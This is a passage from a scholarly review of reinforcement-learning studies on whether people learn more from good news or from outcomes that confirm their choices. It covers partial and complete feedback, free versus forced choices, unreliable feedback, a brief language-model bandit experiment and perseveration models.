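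Ni and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2017 task. Their 27 participants chose between symbols in 25/75, 25/25 and 75/75 pairs, plus an added 40/60 pair, once with gains and once with losses. When the researchers fitted the starting value, the learning rate for bad surprises was larger than the rate for good ones. They then tested 29 more people with payout probabilities that drifted over 100 trials. With fitted starting values, the rate for bad surprises was again larger, whether people could gain, lose or do both.

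Their data also suggest that low starting values could explain why people come to prefer one of two equally good symbols. In the 75/75 pair with gains, people with lower starting values had stronger preferences (a correlation of −0.60), as expected if an early win keeps them from trying the other symbol. In the 25/25 pair, the correlation was weaker (−0.26) and not significant. Low starting values therefore seem less likely to explain the strong preferences that Lefebvre and colleagues saw in their least rewarding pair, although 27 people are too few to say that the two correlations differ.

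The assumed starting value might also explain some of the disagreement between laboratories. If people initially expect a value between the worst and best outcomes but the model starts them at zero, the fitted rates shift toward a negativity bias. Two of the first three bandit-type studies that Ni and colleagues list as finding such a bias started at zero. This is a partial explanation at best, because one of the studies they list as finding the opposite bias also started at zero, and the starting values they fitted to their own participants were close to the worst possible outcome, where assuming zero would have little effect on the fitted rates.

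### Risk and age

Risk aversion is easier to examine in a task that includes a sure option. In *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* (Rosenbaum, Grassie and Hartley, 2022), 62 people aged 8 to 27 chose between machines with fixed or variable rewards. For example, one machine always gave 40 points, and another gave 80 or nothing with equal probability. Adolescents chose the fixed-reward machines more often than younger and older participants did, and in the two-rate model they gave more weight to outcomes that were worse than expected.

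The link between the two findings is the settling value. A learner's estimate of the gambling machine settles at

80 × αc+ / (αc+ + αc−)

With equal rates, the gamble's learned value averages 40, the same as the sure machine's. With αc+ = 0.1 and αc− = 0.3 it averages 20, so the sure machine looks twice as good. But a person with equal rates could also prefer the sure machine if 80 points feel like 65 to them, because the gamble is then worth 32.5 on average, less than the certain 40.

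The journal's reviewers raised this objection and asked Rosenbaum and colleagues to fit models in which each additional point is worth less than the last. They also noted that people who keep choosing the sure machine get few outcomes that are better or worse than they expected, which leaves less data for estimating their learning rates.

The one exception Lefebvre and colleagues knew of, a 2012 study by Niv and colleagues, found a higher learning rate for bad surprises. Lefebvre's group suggested that Pavlovian conditioning (learning what a cue predicts without having to act) might explain the difference. But the same issue probably affects that study, which introduced the choice between sure and risky options that Rosenbaum's group later used. The sure option seems at least as good an explanation, because people who dislike risk can choose it, and the model can only represent that dislike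 through its learning rates.

The study of adolescence by Xia and colleagues (2021) points in the opposite direction. Its fitted learning rate for bad surprises was close to zero, which is an extreme positivity bias. The available studies don't support a simple rise or fall in positivity bias with age. As a reviewer pointed out, Rosenbaum's study also can't show whether anyone's bias changes as they grow up, because it was cross-sectional and compared different people at different ages.

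### Learning win pairs better than loss pairs

A finding with a similar name but a different explanation comes from the value learning task, in which choosing from one pair of pictures can win points and choosing from another can lose them. In the win pair, the better picture wins 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20. In the loss pair, the better picture loses 20 per cent of the time and the worse one 80. The pairs look equally hard, but people learn to choose the better picture more reliably in the win pair.

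The advantage for win pairs is a difference between two pairs, whereas a positivity bias is a difference in learning from good and bad surprises, which occur in both pairs. In the loss pair, losing nothing is a good surprise. Hao, Cabrera-Haro and colleagues (2022), in *Why do valence asymmetries emerge in value learning?*, fitted an ordinary Q-learning model with a single learning rate to data from 191 people who had learned the task. Every Q-value started at zero, and outcomes were coded as 1, 0 and −1. Simulations of the fitted model reproduced the advantage for win pairs. A smaller advantage remained even when the researchers used the learning rate (0.27) and inverse temperature (about 9) that earned the most points.

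The cause is that people update only the value of the picture they choose. In the win pair, the better picture's value soon rises above zero, so the learner keeps choosing it and its value approaches 0.8. The worse picture's value stays between 0 and 0.2, which leaves a wide gap between the two. In the loss pair, the learner drops the worse picture as soon as its value falls below the other's. With a learning rate of 0.2, two losses take its value to −0.36, and if the learner then stops choosing it, the value stays there, well short of the true −0.8. The better picture's value settles around −0.2, so the gap is small and choices stay noisy.

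This account depends on the starting value. The loss pair is the win pair with 1 subtracted from every outcome, and the softmax rule depends only on differences between values. A learner who began each pair at its own midpoint, 0.5 for wins and −0.5 for losses, would therefore do equally well on both. An advantage for win pairs is thus not evidence of a positivity bias. Hao and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage with a block of pure exploration at the start, which would give people better initial estimates.

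### Pleasant or confirming

Even a precise estimate of the bias under partial feedback would not show whether people favor good news or confirmation of their choices. A win from the chosen symbol is both pleasant and confirming, and a loss is neither, so both preferences predict the same learning.

Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledged that they could not distinguish positivity bias from confirmation bias, and the partial-feedback experiment by Palminteri and colleagues has the same limitation. More participants or longer sessions would not help, because the two hypotheses differ only in how people learn from the outcome of the symbol they rejected, which these experiments did not show.

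## Learning when both outcomes are shown

Showing people the outcome of the symbol they didn't choose makes it possible to distinguish a valence bias, which favors good news, from a confirmation bias, which favors news that supports their choice. If someone picks A and then sees that B would have won, a valence bias predicts that they learn more from this than they would from seeing that B would have lost (αu+ greater than αu−), and a confirmation bias predicts that they learn less (αu− greater than αu+).

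People might also favour good outcomes only for the symbol they chose, and learn equally from good and bad outcomes for the symbol they rejected. Palminteri and colleagues designed their 2017 complete-feedback experiment to distinguish between these three possibilities.

### Two groups of 20

The experiment that showed both outcomes ran alongside a partial-feedback experiment with the same pairs of symbols. Each session had one 50/50 pair, two 75/25 pairs and one reversing pair. Each pair appeared 24 times, and participants then did a second session with new symbols. Good outcomes won a point and bad ones lost a point. There was no time limit, but to move on, participants had to press the key that matched the position of their outcome on the screen, which required them to look at it.

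One group of 20 participants saw only the outcomes of their own choices. Their αc+ was larger than their αc− (P = 0.03), as in the earlier experiments by Lefebvre's group. This evidence is modest because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about an eighth of the estimated difference to nearly twice it, so the true bias could have been very small.

The other 20 people saw both outcomes. The researchers fitted four learning rates for each person and compared them using an analysis of variance, which separates overall differences from interactions.

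| Comparison | What it would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good against bad surprises, averaged over both symbols | Valence bias | F = 0.2, P > 0.6 |
| Chosen against rejected symbol, averaged over good and bad surprises | Learning more from one's own outcomes | F = 0.5, P > 0.4 |
| Whether the good–bad difference changes between the chosen and the rejected symbol | Confirmation bias | F = 119.2, P ≈ 0.000000001 |

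Separate tests showed opposite asymmetries for the chosen and rejected symbols. αc+ was larger than αc− (P = 0.0017), and αu− was larger than αu+ (P = 0.000006). People also learned about as much from the rejected symbol's outcomes as from the chosen symbol's, so they seem to have paid attention to both, although the key press only made them look at the chosen symbol's outcome.

The interaction's F of 119.2 is equivalent to a t of 10.9, much larger than the t values for the two asymmetries that produce it, which were 3.6 for the chosen symbol and 6.2 for the rejected one. If the two asymmetries varied independently from person to person, their sum could not give a t above about 7.2. People with a weak asymmetry for one symbol must therefore have tended to have a strong one for the other.

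The model fitting probably causes this. Under the softmax rule, choices depend only on the difference between the two Q-values. If the fitting procedure raises αc+ and αu+ and lowers αc− and αu−, both Q-values rise but their difference changes little, so the model fits the choices almost as well. However, the chosen symbol's asymmetry becomes larger and the rejected symbol's becomes smaller. The choices therefore constrain the total of the two asymmetries much better than its division between the symbols.

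A valence bias also raises both positive learning rates and lowers both negative ones, so the F of 0.2 is weaker evidence against a valence bias than it looks. A confirmation bias describes these 20 people far better than a pure valence bias does, but they could also have had a modest valence bias that the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect.

Palminteri and colleagues also fitted separate learning rates to each kind of pair. The size of the bias did not differ significantly between the 50/50, 75/25 and reversing pairs in either experiment. Under partial feedback, the test for a bias gave a larger F in this analysis (26.4) than in the main one (about 5.8, converted from t = 2.4). The larger F is not better evidence, because a separate fit to the 50/50 pair uses only 48 choices per person, and estimates from so few choices can be systematically wrong.

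Under complete feedback, learning rates were lower on average in the reversing pair than in the 75/25 pairs. This is surprising because a higher rate helps a learner catch up after a change, and earlier studies had found that people learn faster when outcomes become unstable. The researchers suggest that participants may not have noticed that one pair differed from the others. It made up only a quarter of the trials, it was mixed in with the stable pairs, and nobody had told participants to watch for changes.

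### Sorting outcomes by whether they support the choice

The model comparison supported the same conclusion as the learning rates. These are the average BIC scores in the complete-feedback experiment (lower is better).

| Model | Average BIC |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | 155.0 |
| Full | 162.0 |
| Perseveration | 165.2 |
| Information | 178.2 |
| One | 179.1 |
| Valence | 180.7 |

The Confirmation model beats the One model by 24 BIC points, even after a 5.3-point penalty for its extra learning rate. The Valence model has the same number of parameters as the Confirmation model but comes last. Splitting the learning rates by good and bad news improves the raw fit by fewer than 4 points, which is less than the penalty.

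The most informative comparison is with the Full model, whose raw fit was only about 3.5 points better. Its two extra parameters would improve the fit by about 2 points even if they fitted only noise. Once a model separates confirming from disconfirming outcomes, using separate learning rates for chosen and unchosen options explains little more.

The averages have errors of about 13 points because some people choose much more predictably than others. Comparisons within each person are far more precise, and in these the Confirmation model's advantage over the Full model was highly significant. The researchers also estimated the probability that each participant's choices came from each model, which averaged 0.89 for the Confirmation model.

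The gain in fit was smaller in absolute terms. Palminteri and colleagues compared people's average choices on each trial with the models' predictions. Allowing different learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes reduced the average squared distance between choices and predictions from 0.064 to 0.056.

The Perseveration model did better than the One model, so repetition matters in these data. The paper lists four free parameters for the Perseveration model but does not specify its learning rates. If one of the four were unnecessary, removing its penalty would lower the score to about 160, which is still worse than 155. But in this model, the tendency to repeat depends only on the most recent choice. A habit that builds up over many choices is a stronger alternative explanation, and the 2017 comparison did not include a model of one.

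Palminteri and colleagues took the Confirmation model's success as support for the view that a single brain system involving dopamine handles learning from both real and hypothetical outcomes. The alternative view is that people learn from real outcomes with subcortical structures and from hypothetical outcomes with a separate system in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers argued that if the systems were separate, the Information model should have fit best, since it gives the chosen and the rejected symbol their own learning rates. Instead, the best model used the same two rates for both symbols and applied them according to whether an outcome supported the choice.

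This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Information model covers only one kind of two-system account, in which neither system distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. Two systems could each learn more from evidence that supports the choice, and their behaviour would fit the Confirmation model just as well. The comparison shows that one rule for both symbols can describe the choices simply, but not how many brain systems carry out that rule.

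The Confirmation model classifies an outcome by the choice it follows, regardless of what the person believed. If someone picks the symbol they value less, perhaps to check on it, and it wins, the model classifies the win as confirming, even though it contradicts what the person expected. Palminteri and colleagues acknowledge that a confirmation bias in the usual Bayesian sense would strengthen a person's initial beliefs, and describe their finding as an implicit strengthening of the current choice.

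### Why the outcomes should not mirror each other

Estimating separate rates for the rejected symbol depends on how the computer draws the outcomes. In the 2017 experiment, it drew the two symbols' outcomes independently, so both could win or both could lose on the same trial. If B always lost when A won, and vice versa, the four learning rates would be almost impossible to separate, even though participants would still see both outcomes.

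Two hypothetical learners start with both symbols valued at 0.5 and choose A. The first has a confirmation bias for both symbols, with αc+ and αu− at 0.3 and αc− and αu+ at 0.1. The second has a bias only for the chosen symbol. Its αc+ is 0.5 and its other three rates are 0.1, so it learns at the same rate from positive and negative prediction errors for the symbol it rejects. This table gives the gap Q(A) − Q(B) after one trial.

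| A's outcome, B's outcome | Bias for both symbols | Bias for the chosen symbol only |
|---|---|---|
| win, loss | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| loss, win | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| win, win | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| loss, loss | +0.10 | 0 |

With mirrored outcomes, only the top two rows can occur, and both learners have the same gaps in those rows. When A wins and B loses, the gap is half the sum of αc+ and αu−, which is 0.6 for both learners. When A loses and B wins, the gap depends in the same way on the sum of αc− and αu+. The gaps would be the same however each sum was divided between its two learning rates.

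Later trials do little to distinguish the two learners. Suppose both keep choosing A, which wins, then loses, then wins again, while B does the opposite. The gap is 0.30 for both learners after the first trial and 0.17 for both after the second. After the third, it is 0.42 for the first learner and 0.38 for the second. With β = 5, they would then choose A again with probabilities of 0.89 and 0.87. An experiment would need a great many trials to detect such a difference while also estimating β.

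In the bottom two rows of the table, the learners differ after one trial. If both symbols lose on that trial, the first learner has a 62 per cent chance of choosing A again and the second has a 50 per cent chance. If both win, the first learner's chance is still 62 per cent and the second's is 73 per cent.

Matching outcomes were least common in the reversing pair, at 28.2 per cent of trials, compared with 37.5 per cent in the 75/25 pairs and 50 per cent in the 50/50 pair. Each participant should have seen them on about 74 of the experiment's 192 trials.

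When the two symbols' outcomes are independent, they sometimes match, and these trials help to show whether a bias extends to the rejected symbol. But on these trials a pure valence bias moves both values in the same direction, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged. The bias becomes visible only later in a session, as the inflated values approach the top of the scale.

Another reason to draw the outcomes independently is that the models assume one symbol's outcome carries no information about the other's, as Chierchia, Soukupová and colleagues (2022) point out in *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence*. If the outcomes mirrored each other, participants who saw only A's outcome could infer that B had won whenever A lost. They might then update both values, while the model updated only one.

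### Slower to change course

A confirmation bias should do the most harm when the better symbol becomes the worse one. In the first 12 trials of the reversing pair, A wins 83 per cent of the time. If a learner always chooses A in these trials and all four rates are 0.2, the gap between the two values reaches about 0.61 on average. If the learner keeps choosing A after the reversal, the gap closes in about 3 trials. With a confirmation bias, where the rates are 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.1 for disconfirming ones, the same choices produce a gap of about 0.85, which takes about 11 of the remaining 12 trials to close. A real learner would sometimes try B and recover sooner, but the bias would still slow the recovery.

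In each experiment, Palminteri and colleagues used the normalised index to split participants into halves with larger and smaller biases. The two halves did equally well when the probabilities were stable. After the reversal, the more biased half chose the better symbol less often, with both partial and complete feedback. The correlation between the index and the share of correct choices after the reversal was −0.66 with partial feedback and −0.47 with complete feedback. In the earlier experiments, where the probabilities never changed, a larger bias was not associated with worse performance.

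More biased people also developed stronger preferences in the 50/50 pair, where neither symbol was better. Preference strength correlated with the bias index at 0.54 under partial feedback and 0.46 under complete feedback. In the split-half comparison, the difference in preference was significant under complete feedback (P = 0.03) but not under partial feedback (P = 0.08).

These correlations show that the fitted bias corresponds to visible behaviour, but they are not independent evidence for it, because the bias is estimated from the same choices it is then used to predict. Someone who keeps choosing the option they favoured before the reversal gets a low learning rate for disconfirming outcomes partly because of those trials. A more convincing test would have estimated each person's bias from the stable pairs and used it to predict their choices in the reversing one. A habit of repeating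 choices would also make people slow to switch.

### Larger samples

Twenty people is a small sample for any claim about how humans learn, and few experiments give complete feedback. Of the ten experiments that Vidal-Perez and colleagues re-analysed, only three showed both outcomes throughout: the 2017 experiment, one with 24 people that mixes free and forced choices, and the online experiment by Sugawara and Katahira.

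Chierchia and colleagues gave the complete-feedback task to 57 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and analysed their choices together with those of the 20 adults from the 2017 study. The Confirmation model again fitted best, ahead of the Information and Valence models and a model of random choice. The learning rate for confirming outcomes exceeded the rate for disconfirming ones by an average of 0.27 in the adolescents and 0.39 in the adults, and both differences were significant.

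The bias did not change with age (a correlation of 0.06), but β rose with age (0.40), so the older participants followed their Q-values more strictly. However, the researchers' simulations showed that a stronger bias and a higher β often have similar effects on behaviour, so it is hard to tell which one changes as people grow up. The adolescents' average bias was 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If the biases followed a normal distribution, about a quarter of the adolescents would have had no bias or the opposite one, although some of that spread must come from noisy estimates.

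The study is a useful replication, but only its adolescent participants are new, and some of its researchers also worked on the 2017 paper. Its model comparison did not include perseveration.

Sugawara and Katahira provide a better test of whether the result replicates, because they worked independently and recruited many more people. They ran the task online with 150 adults in Japan and excluded seven, six for pressing keys before the symbols appeared and one for always choosing the symbol on the right. The remaining 143 were aged 19 to 72. Each did both the partial-feedback and complete-feedback versions, with the same kinds of pairs and 192 trials per version. People had 1.5 seconds to choose, and the outcomes stayed on screen for a fixed 1.5 seconds.

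Both findings replicated with the same learning-rate models as in 2017. Under partial feedback, αc+ was larger than αc− (P = 0.000006), and under complete feedback there was a large interaction in the direction of a confirmation bias (F = 155.21). Sugawara and Katahira also refitted the 2017 data and got nearly the same statistics as the original paper, so an error in the original analysis is unlikely.

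The two studies have similar F values but different effect sizes, because F also increases with sample size. Dividing each t by the square root of the number of people gives the average bias in standard deviations. Under partial feedback, this is 0.54 in the 2017 experiment and 0.39 online. Under complete feedback, it is 2.4 in the 2017 experiment and 1.0 online.

The smaller effect in the online experiment is more likely due to its conditions than to exaggeration in the 20-person study. The online participants were older and more varied, had to choose quickly, and did not have to press a key to show that they had seen their outcome. All of this could make choices noisier and the fitted rates less consistent between people. Small studies often report exaggerated effects because only large effects reach significance, but an effect half as large as the complete-feedback result would still have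 been highly significant with 20 people.

The online experiment therefore confirms that the pattern of learning rates appears reliably in fits of this kind of model. It is less certain that biased learning causes the pattern. When Sugawara and Katahira added to the model a habit of repeating choices that builds up gradually, the confirmation bias disappeared from the online data. Godara also found both biases in fits to simulated learners that had neither.

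## Free choices, forced choices and doubtful feedback

If people learn more from outcomes that support their own decisions, the asymmetry in learning rates should disappear when a computer picks the symbol for them and then shows whether it won. The win is worth just as much and gives the same information about the symbol, but it no longer confirms a choice the participant made. If people instead learn more from good news in general, the asymmetry should remain, since a win is good news whoever picked the symbol.

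Chambon, Thero and colleagues ran this test in *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices* (2020). Their four experiments had 24, 24, 30 and 20 participants, who each completed 360 to 720 trials. On free trials, people chose between two symbols as usual. On forced trials, the computer told them which symbol to pick, and they pressed the key for it. People gave good outcomes more weight than bad ones after free choices but weighted both equally after forced choices, according to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary by ENS, the Paris university that houses the lead researchers' laboratories.

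### Estimating learning from forced trials

On a forced trial, the participant makes no choice for the softmax rule to explain. The model still updates the symbol's value after the outcome, but the forced learning rate has to be estimated from the free choices that follow. Suppose A and B both have a value of 0.5, the computer picks A, and A wins. With β = 5, the participant has a 62 per cent chance of choosing A on the next free trial if the forced learning rate is 0.2, and a 56 per cent chance if it is 0.1. These probabilities are close, so a single forced trial gives little information about the learning rate.

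Scientific American's *We Learn Faster When We Aren't Told What Choices to Make* reports that learning was also slower after forced choices. People may have paid less attention when the computer was choosing, but inattention alone should shrink both learning rates in the same proportion and leave the normalised index unchanged. Equal rates need another explanation, if they really are equal. With 20 to 30 people in each experiment, the studies could easily have missed a bias that was smaller but still present.

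*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reuses the design and plots the human results with a model that has two learning rates for free trials but only one for forced trials. This model can't show a bias on forced trials because it assumes there is none. Evidence that the two forced-trial learning rates are equal has to come from a model that estimates them separately.

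Equal learning rates for good and bad outcomes on forced trials could also hide a bias towards existing opinions. On free trials, people mostly pick the symbol they already value more, so a win supports both their choice and their opinion. On forced trials, the computer may pick either symbol. Someone who learns mainly from outcomes that fit their opinion would learn more from wins when the computer picks their favourite, and more from losses when it picks the other symbol. If it picks each about equally often, these differences roughly cancel and the two fitted rates come out alike.

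To check this, researchers would have to split the forced trials by which symbol the person favoured at the time. Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019), in *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, found that learning rates were lower for instructed choices than for free ones, and lower still when the instruction conflicted with the values the participant had learned. Learned values therefore do affect learning on forced trials, but this result doesn't show whether they affect learning from good and bad outcomes differently.

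### Rich pairs, poor pairs and withheld presses

Chambon and colleagues also varied how often the symbols won. In rich pairs, one symbol won 90 per cent of the time and the other 60. In poor pairs, the figures were 40 and 10. Bad outcomes are therefore rare in rich pairs, and good outcomes are rare in poor pairs. If people learned more from good outcomes only because rare outcomes stand out, the asymmetry should have reversed in the rich pairs. In his 2015 experiments, Gershman had tested a theory with a similar prediction and found little support for it.

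The bias was present in both kinds of pair. Palminteri, who led the study with Chambon, told Scientific American that participants were "not capable of adjusting the bias as a function of the environment" and that the bias seemed hardwired. "Hardwired" goes well beyond the evidence, because a few hundred trials in one experiment can't show what people would do with longer practice or if they were told which pairs were rich.

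The researchers also had people make some choices by pressing a key and others by not pressing. The bias was the same either way, so it doesn't depend on making a movement. In the forced trials, participants pressed a key but showed no bias. These results rule out a habit of repeating particular movements as the explanation. A habit of repeating decisions could still explain the bias, and when Vidal-Perez and colleagues allowed for one in their re-analysis, the plain difference between the learning rates was no longer significant in two of the four experiments.

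One experiment, with 24 people, included complete feedback. After free choices, people learned more from wins for the symbol they had picked and from losses for the one they had rejected, as in Palminteri and colleagues' 2017 study. This pattern disappeared after forced choices. A general preference for good news can't explain either result, so Chambon and colleagues call the effect a choice-confirmation bias.

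### Why choosing might matter

The researchers attribute these results to a sense of control. People who believe they caused an outcome have a reason to learn from it, since they can cause it again, so good outcomes strengthen the actions that produced them. This explains the faster learning on free trials, but it explains the asymmetry less well. A bad outcome that people caused themselves should be just as useful, because they can avoid it next time.

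After choosing between two equally good symbols, people may also come to like the chosen one a little more and the rejected one a little less, simply because they made the choice, which makes the decision feel better justified. This revaluation happens only after a person's own decisions, and it could produce the whole free-choice pattern without any bias in learning. Suppose someone learns from wins and losses at the same rate, 0.2, and each free choice also adds 0.05 to the chosen symbol's value. Starting from 0.5, a win takes the value to 0.65 and a loss takes it to 0.45. A model without the bonus can match these changes only with a learning rate of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses. Forced trials have no bonus, so the two fitted rates are equal.

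A purely statistical explanation is that the higher of two noisy estimates is usually too high, as in the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the prize most. If two symbols both win half the time and a person currently estimates their chances at 0.4 and 0.6, a free choice looks worth 0.6, but a symbol picked at random looks worth only 0.5. This could explain why people like having a choice. It explains the learning rates less well, because overestimating a symbol should lead to more frequent disappointments but doesn't change how much a person learns from each one.

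Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues tested whether these explanations account for the liking for choice itself in *Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control*. Participants first decided whether to choose between two pictures or take one that the computer had selected. Across 58 people, 64 per cent of decisions were for the free option. The preference was about as strong when one free picture was always rewarded and the other never was (66 per cent) as when both were rewarded half the time (65 per cent). Revaluation and the winner's curse both predict a weaker preference in the first case, because the right choice is obvious and there is nothing to justify or misjudge. In the published version, *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, people in that first case won slightly less often with the free option (98.9 per cent) than with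 the forced one (100 per cent), because they occasionally picked the wrong picture.

In a further experiment with 36 people, participants were indifferent between the two options only when the computer's picture won about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the better free picture. Munuera and colleagues then weakened people's apparent control over the outcome. Participants used earlier rewards when they could attribute the result to their own choice, but ignored them when they seemed to have lost control. This is the closest link here between control and learning, but the experiments mostly measured how much people like choosing. They make control a more plausible cause of the learning asymmetry without testing it directly.

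People also seem to stick to what they have chosen freely. In *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, participants switched between tasks that they sometimes chose and sometimes were assigned. In two of the experiments, rewards influenced the next choice of task more after a free choice than after a forced one. But participants also tended to repeat a task more if they had chosen it themselves, and stable preferences for one task explained only part of this. If only free choices build a habit of repetition, forced trials will look unbiased for a reason unrelated to learning.

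### Skill and luck

People can also misjudge how much control they have. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), participants hit cartoon moles on a touchscreen. In some stretches, success depended on how close the hit was to the mole's centre, and in others it was random. Participants didn't know when the rule changed, and after each result they had to say whether it reflected skill or chance. The 51 people in the analysis said "skill" significantly more often after a success than after a failure.

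The model separates two possible causes. In it, a person has a rough idea of how close to the centre a hit must land and compares each result with that idea. A result that doesn't fit counts as evidence that the feedback is random. Someone who thinks the target zone is larger than it is will expect a poor hit to succeed, and will blame chance when it fails. The model also allows successes and failures to carry different weights.

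Participants imagined the zone as almost twice its real size on average, and they gave successes more weight than failures. The inflated zone mattered more to the fit. The full model's AIC, a score similar to the BIC, averaged 463.9. It rose to 483.3 when the model weighted both kinds of feedback equally, and to 525.5 when it used the zone's true size.

Choosing between symbols in a bandit task doesn't require aim, so an inflated view of one's aim can't explain the results of those tasks. But the experiment does show that a belief about what caused an outcome can produce much of what looks like selective learning. Such beliefs may also explain why free and forced trials differ, since people have little reason to take credit for a choice the computer made.

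### Brain responses to free and forced outcomes

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, provides a check that doesn't depend on fitted learning rates. Giersiepen, Schütz-Bosbach and Kaiser (2024), in *My choice, my actions*, compared free choices with two kinds of forced choice, one whose outcomes mattered for later actions and one whose outcomes did not. Feedback after free choices produced a larger N100, an early response to a stimulus, and a stronger theta rhythm over the middle of the frontal scalp than feedback after either kind of forced choice. The Reward Positivity, a later response that differs between good and bad outcomes, appeared only after free choices.

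These findings resemble the two differences in learning rates. In her doctoral thesis, *Control and Consequence*, Giersiepen (2025) describes the early boost as the same for good and bad outcomes, which fits faster learning overall on free trials. The later response depends on whether the outcome was good, which fits the asymmetry in learning rates. The usefulness of the outcome didn't explain the boost, which counts against the idea that people ignore forced outcomes because they can't use them. However, as with Lefebvre and colleagues' brain scans, a stronger response to winning could mean that people enjoyed the win more, not that they learned more from it.

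An older imaging study by Kool and colleagues (2013) gives a reason for caution. People estimated a higher chance of winning for gambles they had chosen than for identical gambles the experimenters imposed on them, but their brains' prediction-error signals when the gambles paid out were the same for both. Choosing a gamble can evidently change what people believe about it without changing how their brains register the result.

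### Feedback that may be false

In all the experiments so far, except the random stretches of the mole game, participants could take the outcomes at face value. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, used a two-armed bandit task with feedback that could be false. Participants did not see whether the chosen symbol had really won. Instead, they saw a report from one of three "feedback agents", which were simple programs. One always reported the true outcome, one did so 75 per cent of the time and one 50 per cent. The instructions gave these figures, and a star rating showed which agent would report on each trial. In each pair, one symbol won 75 per cent of the time and the other 25. The main study had 204 participants, who each did eight blocks of 45 trials and earned a bonus based on the true outcomes.

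Doubt like this might strengthen a positivity bias, because a person who wants to have chosen well can accept a reported win and dismiss a reported loss as a lie. This is partly sound reasoning. If a symbol really wins 75 per cent of the time, a win reported by the 75 per cent agent is true nine times out of ten, but a reported loss is as likely to be false as true. An ideal learner would take this into account, and would ignore reports from the 50 per cent agent, which are no better than a coin toss.

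Instead of learning rates, the researchers fitted "credit assignment" parameters:

Q(t+1) = (1 − f)Q(t) + CA · F

Here F is +1 for a reported win and −1 for a reported loss, f is the rate at which the old value fades, and CA is the amount of credit the report adds or removes. Ordinary Q-learning with outcomes of +1 and −1 is a special case, because multiplying its rule by β gives this equation with f = α and CA = αβ. A larger CA after reported wins than after reported losses therefore corresponds to αc+ being greater than αc−. The model also included a gradual habit of repeating choices. The next table gives the estimates for each agent.

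| Agent tells the truth | CA after a reported win | CA after a reported loss | Average normalised bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 1.83 | 1.25 | 0.17 |
| 75% of the time | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 50% of the time | 0.61 | −0.03 | 0.39 |

People learned more from the more reliable agents, as they should. With the two unreliable agents, they learned from reported wins, but the credit for reported losses was not significantly different from zero. This was true even of the coin-toss agent, although a smaller first study of 104 people found no evidence of learning from such an agent.

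Whether doubt made the bias larger depends on the measure. The plain difference between the two kinds of credit was 0.58 for the truthful agent, 0.71 for the 75 per cent agent and 0.64 for the 50 per cent agent, with no significant differences between them. The normalised bias was more than twice as large for the unreliable agents. A reviewer, whose comments appear with *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, pointed out that this could follow from the arithmetic, because people learn less from unreliable sources and the same difference gives a larger index when total learning is smaller. The researchers replied that both measures are legitimate, just as a pay rise can be small in pounds and large in per cent, but they softened their claim and called the evidence equivocal. In the smaller study, the bias grew on both measures.

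Another reviewer objected to the researchers' benchmark, a learner who applies Bayes' rule to the task as the instructions describe it. The researchers had treated people's departures from this benchmark as biases. The reviewer argued that Bayesian learning isn't necessarily correct learning, and that a Bayesian learner with different prior beliefs or goals, or one that forms habits to save effort, could behave as the participants did. In reply, the researchers described their benchmark more carefully as an idealised one and left richer models to later work.

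This objection matters for the rest of the bandit literature too, because most of the earlier experiments define "unbiased" as having equal learning rates for good and bad surprises, whereas this one uses a Bayesian learner as the benchmark. Simulated Bayesian learners had a *negativity* bias when the researchers fitted them with the credit model, so a person who gave equal credit to wins and losses would already be more positive than the benchmark. For 71 per cent of people, a credit model without separate values for wins and losses fitted better than a Bayesian model based on the literal instructions. When the Bayesian model allowed for mistaken beliefs about the agents' honesty, the credit model fitted better for only 54 per cent, which is not significantly more than half.

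The reviewer who questioned the measure also worried that a habit of repeating choices could be mistaken for the bias, and suggested sometimes giving feedback without a choice. Vidal-Perez and colleagues replied by citing the result from Chambon's group. If the bias exists only after free choices, removing the choice also removes the bias the experiment is trying to measure.

### Language models in the same tasks

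Schubert and colleagues gave these tasks to Claude v1.3, an early version of Anthropic's language model, as a text game about slot machines in casinos. Each prompt listed the earlier plays and their payouts and asked which machine to choose next. With partial feedback, over 50 runs of 96 trials, the fitted learning rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones, a far stronger asymmetry than in people. At those rates, the learned value of a machine that pays half the time would settle at about 0.90. With complete feedback, the asymmetry reversed for the unchosen machine, as in the human experiments. When the prompt described somebody else as playing, the asymmetry disappeared.

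The result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from a single model that is several generations old, but it is still useful for checking how the bias is interpreted. The researchers found the same pattern in small networks they trained from scratch on bandit tasks, and concluded that the asymmetry may be a rational response to such tasks. A motive such as protecting one's self-esteem is therefore not needed to produce it. But they estimated the learning rates with the same kind of fixed-rate model used for humans, so learning that slows with experience could have produced an apparent bias here too.

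## Can a habit of repeating choices look like a learning bias?

*Perseveration* is a tendency to repeat past choices whatever their outcomes. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, mention two common explanations, that people form habits or that they come to like an option more because they picked it. Unequal learning rates also make people repeat their choices, so a researcher who fits a model without perseveration can mistake a habit for a learning bias. Katahira (2018) demonstrated this problem with simulations. Researchers have argued since then about how much of the published bias remains when the model includes both perseveration and unequal learning rates.

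### The choice trace and the hybrid model

A model of perseveration needs a record of past choices that ignores outcomes. Researchers call it a *choice trace*, C, and keep one for each option. After every choice, the trace of the chosen option moves towards 1 and the trace of the other moves towards 0:

C(t+1) = C(t) + τ(1 − C(t)), for the chosen option

C(t+1) = C(t) + τ(0 − C(t)), for the unchosen option

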